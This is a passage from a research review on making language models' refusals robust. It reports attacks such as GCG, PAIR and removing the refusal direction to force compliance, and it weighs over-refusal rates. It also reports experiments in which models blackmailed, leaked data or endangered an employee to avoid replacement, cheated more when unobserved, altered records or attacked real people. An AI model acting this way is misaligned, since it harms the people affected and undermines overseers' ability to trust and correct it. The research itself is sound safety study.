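- Repetition puts the original request to the model 1,000 times.
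- The sampled-prompt attack uses prompts from the diffusion model.

The table gives attack success rates. The worst case counts a request as a success if any of the five attacks worked.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random perturbation | Repetition | Sampled prompts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding disturbance | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
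| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT (with GCG) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Prompt variants only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Prompt variants and disturbance | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Latent training and training on prompt variants protected the model against different attacks. Training on variants alone cut the success rate of the sampled-prompt attack from 98% to 23%, while latent training left it at 94%. Random perturbation succeeded 88% of the time after training on variants and 0% after latent training. Combining the two methods gave a worst-case attack success rate of 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the rates were 18% and 75%.

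The rates for random perturbation are high partly because the attacker gets 1,000 attempts per request. But latent training reduced the rate to 0% under the same conditions, so the number of attempts does not explain the difference between the methods.

The sampled-prompt attack uses the same kind of generator as the training data, so for models trained on variants it tests new requests rather than new styles. Almost all of the combined method's advantage comes from this attack. Each of the other four attacks succeeded 1% to 4% of the time against MixAT and 0% to 8% of the time against the combined method. PAIR comes closer to testing new styles, because a different model rewrites the requests in its own way. It succeeded 13% of the time both against training on variants alone and against training with embedding disturbances alone.

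The best-controlled comparison is between training on style variants and training with embedding perturbations, because Hu and colleagues trained both models themselves with the same number of weight updates. For latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and MixAT, they used published models, which had been trained on different data.

Hu and colleagues gave the past tense and translation as their main examples of what earlier training misses, but they tested neither. None of their five attacks used a set of requests in verse, legal prose or dialect either. Their results show that natural-sounding prompts can defeat a model that withstands optimised attacks, and that training on similar prompts helps. It remains unclear whether the combined method would protect a model against rewordings such as the past tense and translation.

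Four tests also measured the same models' usefulness. The first column gives the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model answered, and the others give accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Training | XSTest answered | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| Embedding disturbance | 46.4% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
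| Latent adversarial training | 44.4% | 61.9% | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2% | 63.6% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| MixAT (with GCG) | 45.6% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 51.3% |
| Prompt variants only | 53.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| Prompt variants and disturbance | 46.4% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 52.1% |

Circuit breakers seem to cause no over-refusal, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their training data, so that result is weak evidence about other harmless requests. Among the other methods, training on variants alone caused the least over-refusal. It lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered by 12.4 points, while every method with disturbances lowered it by about 20. Knowledge scores barely changed, except that latent training lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 4.5 points and MixAT lowered the MMLU score by 2.6.

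### How many variants, and which ones

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of prompts per harmful behaviour in their combined method. The sampled-prompt attack succeeded 54% of the time with one prompt per behaviour and 22% of the time with 16. The models still answered about 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing more in general. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main results, which also used 16 prompts. The model in the main results answered more harmless requests (46.4%), so the models in this experiment were probably more cautious overall.

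The choice of variants mattered even more than the number. For each behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and ranked them by how likely the untrained model was to respond with the harmful answer. They then trained one model on the 16 highest-ranked prompts and another on the 16 lowest, and compared them at equal rates of answering harmless requests. The first resisted the sampled-prompt attack on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. A model trained on a single high-ranked prompt per behaviour resisted it on 46%.

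For style variants, this suggests testing each rewrite on the model before training and keeping only those that get harmful answers. Irpan and colleagues selected their consistency training pairs in a similar way. If a model already refuses a request in bureaucratic prose, training on another refusal in that style probably teaches it little. But differences in prompt quality could also explain the experiment's result, since some of the diffusion model's lowest-ranked samples may have been badly written or may not have asked for anything harmful.

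### Combining rewritten prompts with disturbances

*MIXAT* allows a closer look at what rewriting contributes, because it tested each ingredient separately. A language model rewrites every harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, so the rewrites change the argument as well as the wording. The full method then searches for a disturbance around the embeddings of the rewrite instead of the original request. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of x, the model trains against the worst point in

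{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Half of the training batches start from rewrites and half from plain requests. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on rewrites in some batches and on disturbed plain requests in others, without combining the two.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The worst case covers seven tests, including plain requests, PAIR and GCG.

| Training | Plain requests | PAIR | GCG | Worst case | XSTest answered |
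|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Rewrites only | 22.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Embedding disturbance only | 0.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent training (published model) | 2.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| DualAT | 0.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Rewrites alone lowered the worst case by 20 points, to 70%, and embedding disturbances alone lowered it by 7.5, to 82.5%. MixAT, which combines them, lowered it by 65, to 25%. No fixed share of that gain belongs to the rewrites, because each method stops attacks that the other misses and the worst case improves only when the model resists every attack on a request. Rewrites cut PAIR's success from 67.5% to 22.5% but did nothing against GCG. Embedding disturbances reduced GCG's success but did nothing against PAIR. MixAT's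 advantage over DualAT is less certain, because with only 40 test requests, a difference of 12.5 points is five requests.

A model can learn from rewrites to refuse persuasive versions of harmful requests without becoming much more likely to refuse plain ones. Training on rewrites alone cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 45% to 2.5% on new requests that used the same persuasion strategies, but only from 25% to 22.5% on plain requests. Zephyr 7B, a model with little safety training, did better on plain requests, where its rate fell from 85% to 17.5%. Qwen2.5-32B did worse, as training on rewrites alone left its worst case at 100% and PAIR's success rate at 92.5%, compared with 7.5% and 2.5% after MixAT.

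Creating the rewrites added less than a dollar to the cost of each training run. The researchers estimate that training Llama 3 8B on a single processor costs $8.30 with MixAT and $7.10 with latent training. MixAT's worst case rose from 25% to 52.5% when they prepared all the adversarial examples in advance, using the original model, instead of updating them during training. A fixed set of style variants may likewise become less useful as training proceeds, although the researchers didn't vary the rewrites separately from the disturbances.

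In both papers, training on variants alone caused less over-refusal than training with embedding disturbances. The figures can't be compared across papers, because the original Llama 3 8B answered 66.0% of the harmless XSTest requests in Hu and colleagues' experiments but 98.0% in the MixAT experiments.

The same caution applies to the worst case, which depends on the attacks the researchers chose. MixAT with added GCG examples had a worst case of 15% in its own paper and 77% when Hu and colleagues attacked it with prompts from a diffusion model. Another kind of natural prompt could also raise the worst case of Hu and colleagues' model.

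### Latent training without harmful requests

If disturbing a model's activations during training can make its behaviour more stable in general, the training data may not need harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tested this with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The inner step disturbed the activations to make the model agree with a statement, and the outer step trained it to answer "I do not agree with this statement" despite the disturbance.

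The training took minutes and used 75 times fewer examples than standard latent training. On Qwen3-8B it brought attack success close to zero for plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model represents good character and avoiding harm in related ways, so that strengthening one strengthens the other.

A less flattering explanation is that the model may have learned to say no under pressure, because every statement in the standard version describes bad behaviour and the correct response is always to disagree. The over-refusal results give some support to both explanations. On a set of harmless requests that sound toxic, the original model refused 53%, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and a model with standard latent training refused 99%. The new method clearly does more than make the model refuse everything, but it did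 increase refusals. Either way, the result shows that attack success can fall sharply across many kinds of prompt without training data that resemble those prompts. It also suggests that such a fall is weak evidence that a model has learned what makes a request harmful.

### Does an English refusal direction work in other languages?

If a model uses the same internal signal to refuse in every language, strengthening that signal in English might also protect users of other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the signal is shared by translating 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. They computed the signal, called the refusal direction, from English prompts and removed it while models read the translations. Compliance rose sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai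 worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more.

Although the signal is largely shared, models refuse much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models distinguishing harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which leaves the refusal signal too weak. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. But it scored 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, where it complied with only 3.5% of the requests. Poor separation may be part of the reason, but this score is a poor predictor of which languages are unsafe.

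Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few training resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, before any change and with the English direction removed or added.

| Language | No change | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
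|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

Results in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, were much like those in English. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model rarely refused to begin with. Adding the English direction only partly made up for this, but it still more than halved compliance without any training examples in either language.

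The compliance figures cover only harmful requests, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. The 2024 experiments showed that adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. In Bashkir, the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests at the layer Ivanova measured, with silhouette scores as low as 0.05, so the added refusals seem unlikely to be selective.

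Ivanova also computed directions from the Bashkir and Tajik prompts and concluded that neither reliably changes refusals in any language. The figures support this for Bashkir in English, where removing its direction left compliance at 5.9%, but not fully for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, so it must contain some of the shared signal. All of these results come from one model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked using related languages.

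Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. However, adding any of these directions led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work in which models represented harmfulness separately from refusal.

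This distinction affects what a model needs to learn from style variants. Models fine-tuned on harmless data often kept the information about harm, so a few refusals in the right style could be enough. In Bashkir and Tajik, much of that information seems to be missing or hard to use. Strengthening an English refusal signal can't help the model recognize which Bashkir requests are harmful, so training on harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir is a more plausible remedy. Dialects such as Glaswegian are probably closer to the Belarusian case, since they share most of their vocabulary with a language the model knows well. However, neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova tested a dialect.

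## Evidence on values other than refusal

A model could refuse to help with fake reviews whether the request is in verse, Glaswegian or French, and still mislead its users, mark down job applicants who write in dialect, or post fake reviews itself when it runs a café's website. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on style variants of refusals and then tested it for these other behaviors. The available evidence comes from experiments that share only part of this design.

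### What a new-behaviour test would look like

A developer could make two copies of a model that has little safety training, then train one on 500 harmful requests, each written in ten styles, and the other on the same requests, each written in ten plain paraphrases. Both copies learn the same refusals. Each also trains on harmless requests, worded like its harmful ones and paired with helpful answers. The copies see the same number of examples and the same harms, so only the range of styles differs.

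The developer then tests the original model and both copies on conduct that the training data never covered. For honesty, a user asks in Glaswegian when a café that doesn't exist closes on Sundays, and the model should admit that it knows of no such café. For fairness, the model rates the same job application in standard English and in African American English. In the last test, the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. It manages a café's website, has a sales target to meet, and comes across the password to a customer's review account. The test is whether it posts a fake review without being asked. A model that had only become more likely to refuse would do badly on the last two tests because it wouldn't rate the application or run the website.

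Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, provide a way to score the results. Let a be a model's average score for acting on some value before training, between 0 and 1, and a′ its score afterwards. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

G is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved or, when negative, the share of the earlier good conduct that it destroyed. Suppose the original model scores 0.60 for honesty, the copy trained on paraphrases scores 0.68, and the copy trained on styles scores 0.70. G is then 0.20 for paraphrases and 0.25 for styles, so most of the gain in the copy trained on styles would come from refusal training of any kind.

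Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, one value at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the activations that the values produced in a model predicted this better (0.45). A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to avoid harm will make it more honest just because the two sound related. Training can also have bad side effects. In work that Liu and colleagues cite, training models to be warmer raised their error rates.

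The experiments varied the value but not the style. Each test scenario also forced a choice between two values, so the scores measure which value a model prioritizes. A model could score lower on honesty in these scenarios without lying more often in ordinary use.

### Do moral judgements survive a change of wording?

Several researchers have measured how stable the moral judgements of existing models are, but none of them isolated style.

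van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A language model edited each dilemma in 11 ways, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Chance could explain that, because the models also failed to agree with themselves in 8.3% of cases when they judged an identical text three times.

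Retelling the dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. One version moved the story into the third person. The other kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon, which is close to a change of register. That version changed 21.3% of the verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the underlying conflict.

These figures may overstate the effect of wording. According to one part of the paper, the models' instructions also varied to suit each format, and changing the instructions had effects of similar size. On unedited dilemmas, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) changed 22.5% of the verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Verdicts also changed most in ambiguous cases, where a thoughtful person might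 also waver.

Studies that translate the dilemmas have a different problem, because a model may understand one language less well than another. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models on moral questions with agreed answers. On its simplest set, accuracy ranged from 86% to 96% in English and from 54% to 87% in Vietnamese. The models that scored lowest in Vietnamese may have had the right values but misread the questions.

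*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) independently varies the language of a dilemma and the language of the model's reasoning. In its main example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model sided with the parents in Chinese but not in English. When the two languages differed, the verdict followed the language of the reasoning. If this is common, rewording the requests in training data may do little to make moral judgements consistent, because this changes the input and may leave the reasoning unchanged.

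*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions with the moral values of native speakers and found few consistent links between them. Differences in users' norms might be a good reason for a model to judge differently in different languages, but this finding is some evidence that those norms don't explain the models' differing judgments.

More consistent verdicts may not be better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral arguments that the models themselves scored. It tested consistency by reversing the order of the options, and validity by checking whether a model resisted a user's premises and identified the moral of a fable. Its subtitle describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable".

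### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

A reward model influences everything a chatbot learns through reinforcement learning, including how honest and how flattering it is. Making its scores less dependent on wording could therefore affect much more than refusals. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* to measure that dependence. They took prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, and altered the text in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing it, adding typos or putting it in quotation marks. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and on some alterations they did worse than guessing.

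Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. Let s be the correct score for an answer y to a prompt x, ỹ a paraphrase of that answer, and RM the score that the model gives. The loss is the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

with α set to 10. For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as extra examples with the same correct score:

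(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − s)²

Adding style variants to safety data is like this second method. Suppose the correct score is 3, and the model gives 2.6 to the original answer and 2.0 to the paraphrase. With the penalty, the loss is 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 3.76, and nearly all of it comes from the disagreement between the two scores. With extra examples, the loss is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16, where the 1 is the squared error on the paraphrase.

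The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer, first on the original items and then on the altered ones.

| Type of item | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
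| Coding and maths | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On altered items, the penalty worked better than the extra examples in every row. It also helped with alterations other than paraphrases, which lowered accuracy on chat items by 15.9 points for the standard model and 8.3 points for the model with the penalty. This resembles passing a test on new styles, although typos and quotation marks are closer to noise than to style.

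Safety is the exception, because both methods made the reward model slightly less accurate on altered safety items than standard training did. The gap between original and altered items narrowed only because accuracy on the originals fell further. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because their training data had no explicit safety examples. As they acknowledge, the data had no coding or maths examples either, yet the penalty helped in those areas. A developer who wants a reward model that scores safety robustly should probably include safety examples among the paraphrases.

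The more robust reward model also led to better chatbot answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and separately to choose answers for further training. A judge preferred the results from the reward model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the paraphrases, so the reward model may have picked up some of its preferences. The comparison measured general quality and did not score honesty or fairness separately. Wu and colleagues also didn't test dialect, an obvious candidate given the bias Mire and colleagues found in reward models.

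### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

Style variants change the request and usually leave the response much the same. A developer can instead change the response to give the reasons for a decision.

OpenAI researchers first reported a method of this kind, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, the developer gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and a response. The developer then trains the same model or another one to produce both from the request. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

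Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also relies on reasons. The hypothesis behind it, described in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), is that a model can work out what to do in situations a rule doesn't cover if it understands why the rule exists, but may struggle if it knows only the rule.

Li and colleagues tested this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which models train on synthetic documents about how they should behave and why. In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different explanations for the same taste in cheese. One set of documents explained the taste as a preference for affordable things, the other as a preference for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the model preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured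 cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

Refusals in ten styles leave the model's motive just as unclear. It may refuse out of concern for the victims, because it has memorised a list of forbidden topics, or because of the reward-seeking that van der Weij and colleagues discuss.

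In a more realistic experiment, Li and colleagues put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning data were short conversations that didn't resemble this task. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases before training and 5% after both document training and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning alone, on responses that included reasoning in the manner of deliberative alignment, the rate was 48%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rates were 54% before training, 7% after both kinds of training, and 14% after fine-tuning alone.

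This is a large effect on conduct outside the fine-tuning task, but the documents added to the total amount of training. They also discussed fear of termination and self-preservation, the motives that the test provokes, so the new task covered a moral subject the model had already seen in training. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

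Another of their experiments gave models equal amounts of training on three specifications that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations, and the third added detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions lowered the rate of harmful actions, so some of the benefit of explanations may come simply from a longer specification. Explanations did more than sub-rules to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

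In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training Claude Sonnet 4 on good actions alone with training it on good actions and the reasons for them. Their tests tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists similar temptations, which lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. Both datasets showed good actions in the same kind of situation, and the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. However, the responses that gave reasons may also have differed in length or quality.

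Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios in which the model itself is tempted. In the advice data, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training the model to advise other people therefore changed its own behaviour, which is the kind of transfer that a new-behaviour test is meant to detect.

Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from their procedure for writing the advice data. The rate of misconduct was about 1% with every step in place, 2% without the step that improved the users' prompts (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without the step that rewrote the model's answers to fit the constitution. Developers of style variants put nearly all their effort into the prompts, so this result suggests that they might achieve more by improving the answers. It doesn't show that varied prompts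 are useless, because the prompt step was meant to improve the prompts rather than diversify them.

They tested variety in a separate experiment, which comes closest to showing that more varied refusal training improves conduct elsewhere. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on harmful requests and varied the text around the users' messages, adding more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. When the training mix included these versions, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The gain was small but statistically significant. However, tool descriptions make a chat look more like agent work, so the training may have helped because it resembled the tests rather than because it was varied. Some of the system prompts also gave reasons to help with the harmful request, which made the examples harder. The experiment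 didn't test rewording the requests, since the users' messages stayed the same.

A good result on one kind of test may also not extend to other kinds. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In a later Anthropic study of other simulated jobs, some agents altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript.

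### When a model recognises the test

These experiments put models in invented situations, which newer models often recognise as tests. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenarios became public, but a model can still suspect a test it hasn't read about.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its pre-release testing of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

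A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws its evidence on whether models act on it from Anthropic's own audit. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, Mythos 5.2's activations linked a belief that it was in a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

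peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect on one task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and other tasks may give different results. But the added line doesn't change the task or mention cheating, so for Fable 5.2 a single sentence of context had a larger effect on honesty than most changes of wording have on refusals.

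A model's statements about right and wrong can also differ from its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking ability, tried to attack real people unconnected to it. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Consistent answers to moral questions in every language would therefore be weak evidence of how a model acts as an agent.

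Text that a language model has rewritten in verse or heavy dialect may look like test material, so a model could behave well in those styles because they seem artificial. In the café experiment, the developer could guard against this by including wordings from real users' messages and by running each scenario with and without a line that announces a test. Suppose the copy trained on styles posts fake reviews in 5% of announced tests and 30% of unannounced ones, while the copy trained on paraphrases does so in 20% of both. The announced tests alone would make training on styles look like a clear success, even though that copy behaves worse than the other when no test is announced.

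## The cost in over-refusal and capability

Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in verse, dialect or legal prose can make it refuse harmless ones too, and can make its other answers worse. The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on which requests researchers test.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest, one of the most common tests of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to resemble harmful ones. Some contain a word with two meanings, some use a figure of speech, and some pair an alarming verb with a harmless target. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, 2026). Its "Hard" subset keeps the prompts closest to real harm. A judge model usually scores the responses. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, the judge sorts them into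 direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both of the last two count as refusals.

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six current models in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts. They refused 6.2% to 32.8% of prompts on OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% on XSTest and 45.2% on FalseReject, so an over-refusal rate means little unless the test is named.

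Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Across all the prompts in that study, including harmful ones, a search for opening refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%. Model judges put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with 11.5% from the judges.

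A separate classifier may also block a request before the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model on better data would not change the 17.4%. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on several everyday safety topics, but it expected the classifiers around the later Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses.

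Refusal tests now also cover audio and biology research. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless audio requests that seem harmful. In *RefusalBench* (2026), the tested models refused 30.2% of biology research prompts overall.

### What the rates mean in ordinary use

For most of these test sets, researchers chose prompts that models tend to refuse, so the rates overstate refusals in everyday conversation. For example, in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of models that generate text by diffusion, two defences kept refusals below 1% on ordinary science, maths and programming questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

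Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are borderline but harmless. The table shows how many it would refuse at GPT-3.5 Turbo's over-refusal rates before past-tense training and after training on the 2% and 5% mixes.

| Refusal rate on borderline messages | Borderline messages refused | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 0.06% |
| 6% | 120 | 0.12% |
| 22% | 440 | 0.44% |

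Even if the model refuses 22% of borderline messages, fewer than one message in 200 overall gets a wrongful refusal. But the table assumes that the model refuses none of the other 98,000 messages. Refusing 0.5% of those would add 490 refusals, more than the borderline group produces. A developer therefore needs to test a sample of ordinary messages as well as borderline ones.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. At the 22% rate, someone whose work makes half of their messages borderline would get 11 refusals in every 100 messages. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign biology prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt set them in a legal context. Even a claim of legal authority could increase refusals, so users who naturally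 write in an official register may be refused more often.

A refusal may drive the user away. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and chat log, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. At those rates, 440 refusals would end roughly 13 to 75 conversations. This is a rough estimate, because Kireyev studied older models in English and included justified refusals. Users who stay may be annoyed or keep retrying. In one log, 41% of the messages sent right after a GPT-3.5 Turbo refusal were empty ones that prompted the model to try again.

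### Why the two rates cannot be subtracted

Training on the 2% past-tense mix cut attack success from 74% to 24% and raised over-refusal from 3% to 6%. In these measurements, an attacker gets 20 attempts per request and a harmless user gets one, so the 50-point drop and the 3-point rise can't be combined into a net gain of 47 points.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 74% success rate over 20 attempts would mean about 6.5% per attempt, and 24% would mean about 1.4%. On that basis, the training lowered attack success by about 5 percentage points per attempt, compared with 50 points over 20 attempts. The true single-attempt rates are probably higher, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

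The two kinds of message also differ in number. Suppose that 50 of the 100,000 messages are single attempts at harmful past-tense requests. The untrained model would answer about 3.3 of them and the model trained on the 2% mix about 0.7, so the training would prevent two or three harmful answers and cause 60 more wrongful refusals. Raising the mix to 5%, where measured attack success was zero, would prevent less than one further harmful answer and cause another 320 wrongful refusals. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on what the harmful answers would enable. Preventing a working weapon recipe could justify refusing thousands of history questions, but preventing a vague paragraph about shoplifting would not.

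### How refusals spread to harmless requests

If a style appears in the safety data only with refusals, a model can learn to treat that style as a sign of danger. Kim and Kim produced this effect with single words. They took 256 harmful requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and paired each with a reason for not helping. They then made five versions of the data, one for each word, and in each version added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 requests containing that word.

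Each model answered fewer harmless requests containing its own word. The share fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". Answers to "money" requests fell even when another word had the refusals, from 60% to 42%, and they fell to 36% when "money" itself did. With 50 test prompts per word, the smaller changes are only a few prompts. Still, the harmful requests and the reasons were the same in all five versions, so the placement of the refusals must explain most of the pattern. A style could be an easier cue than a word because it affects every line of a request.

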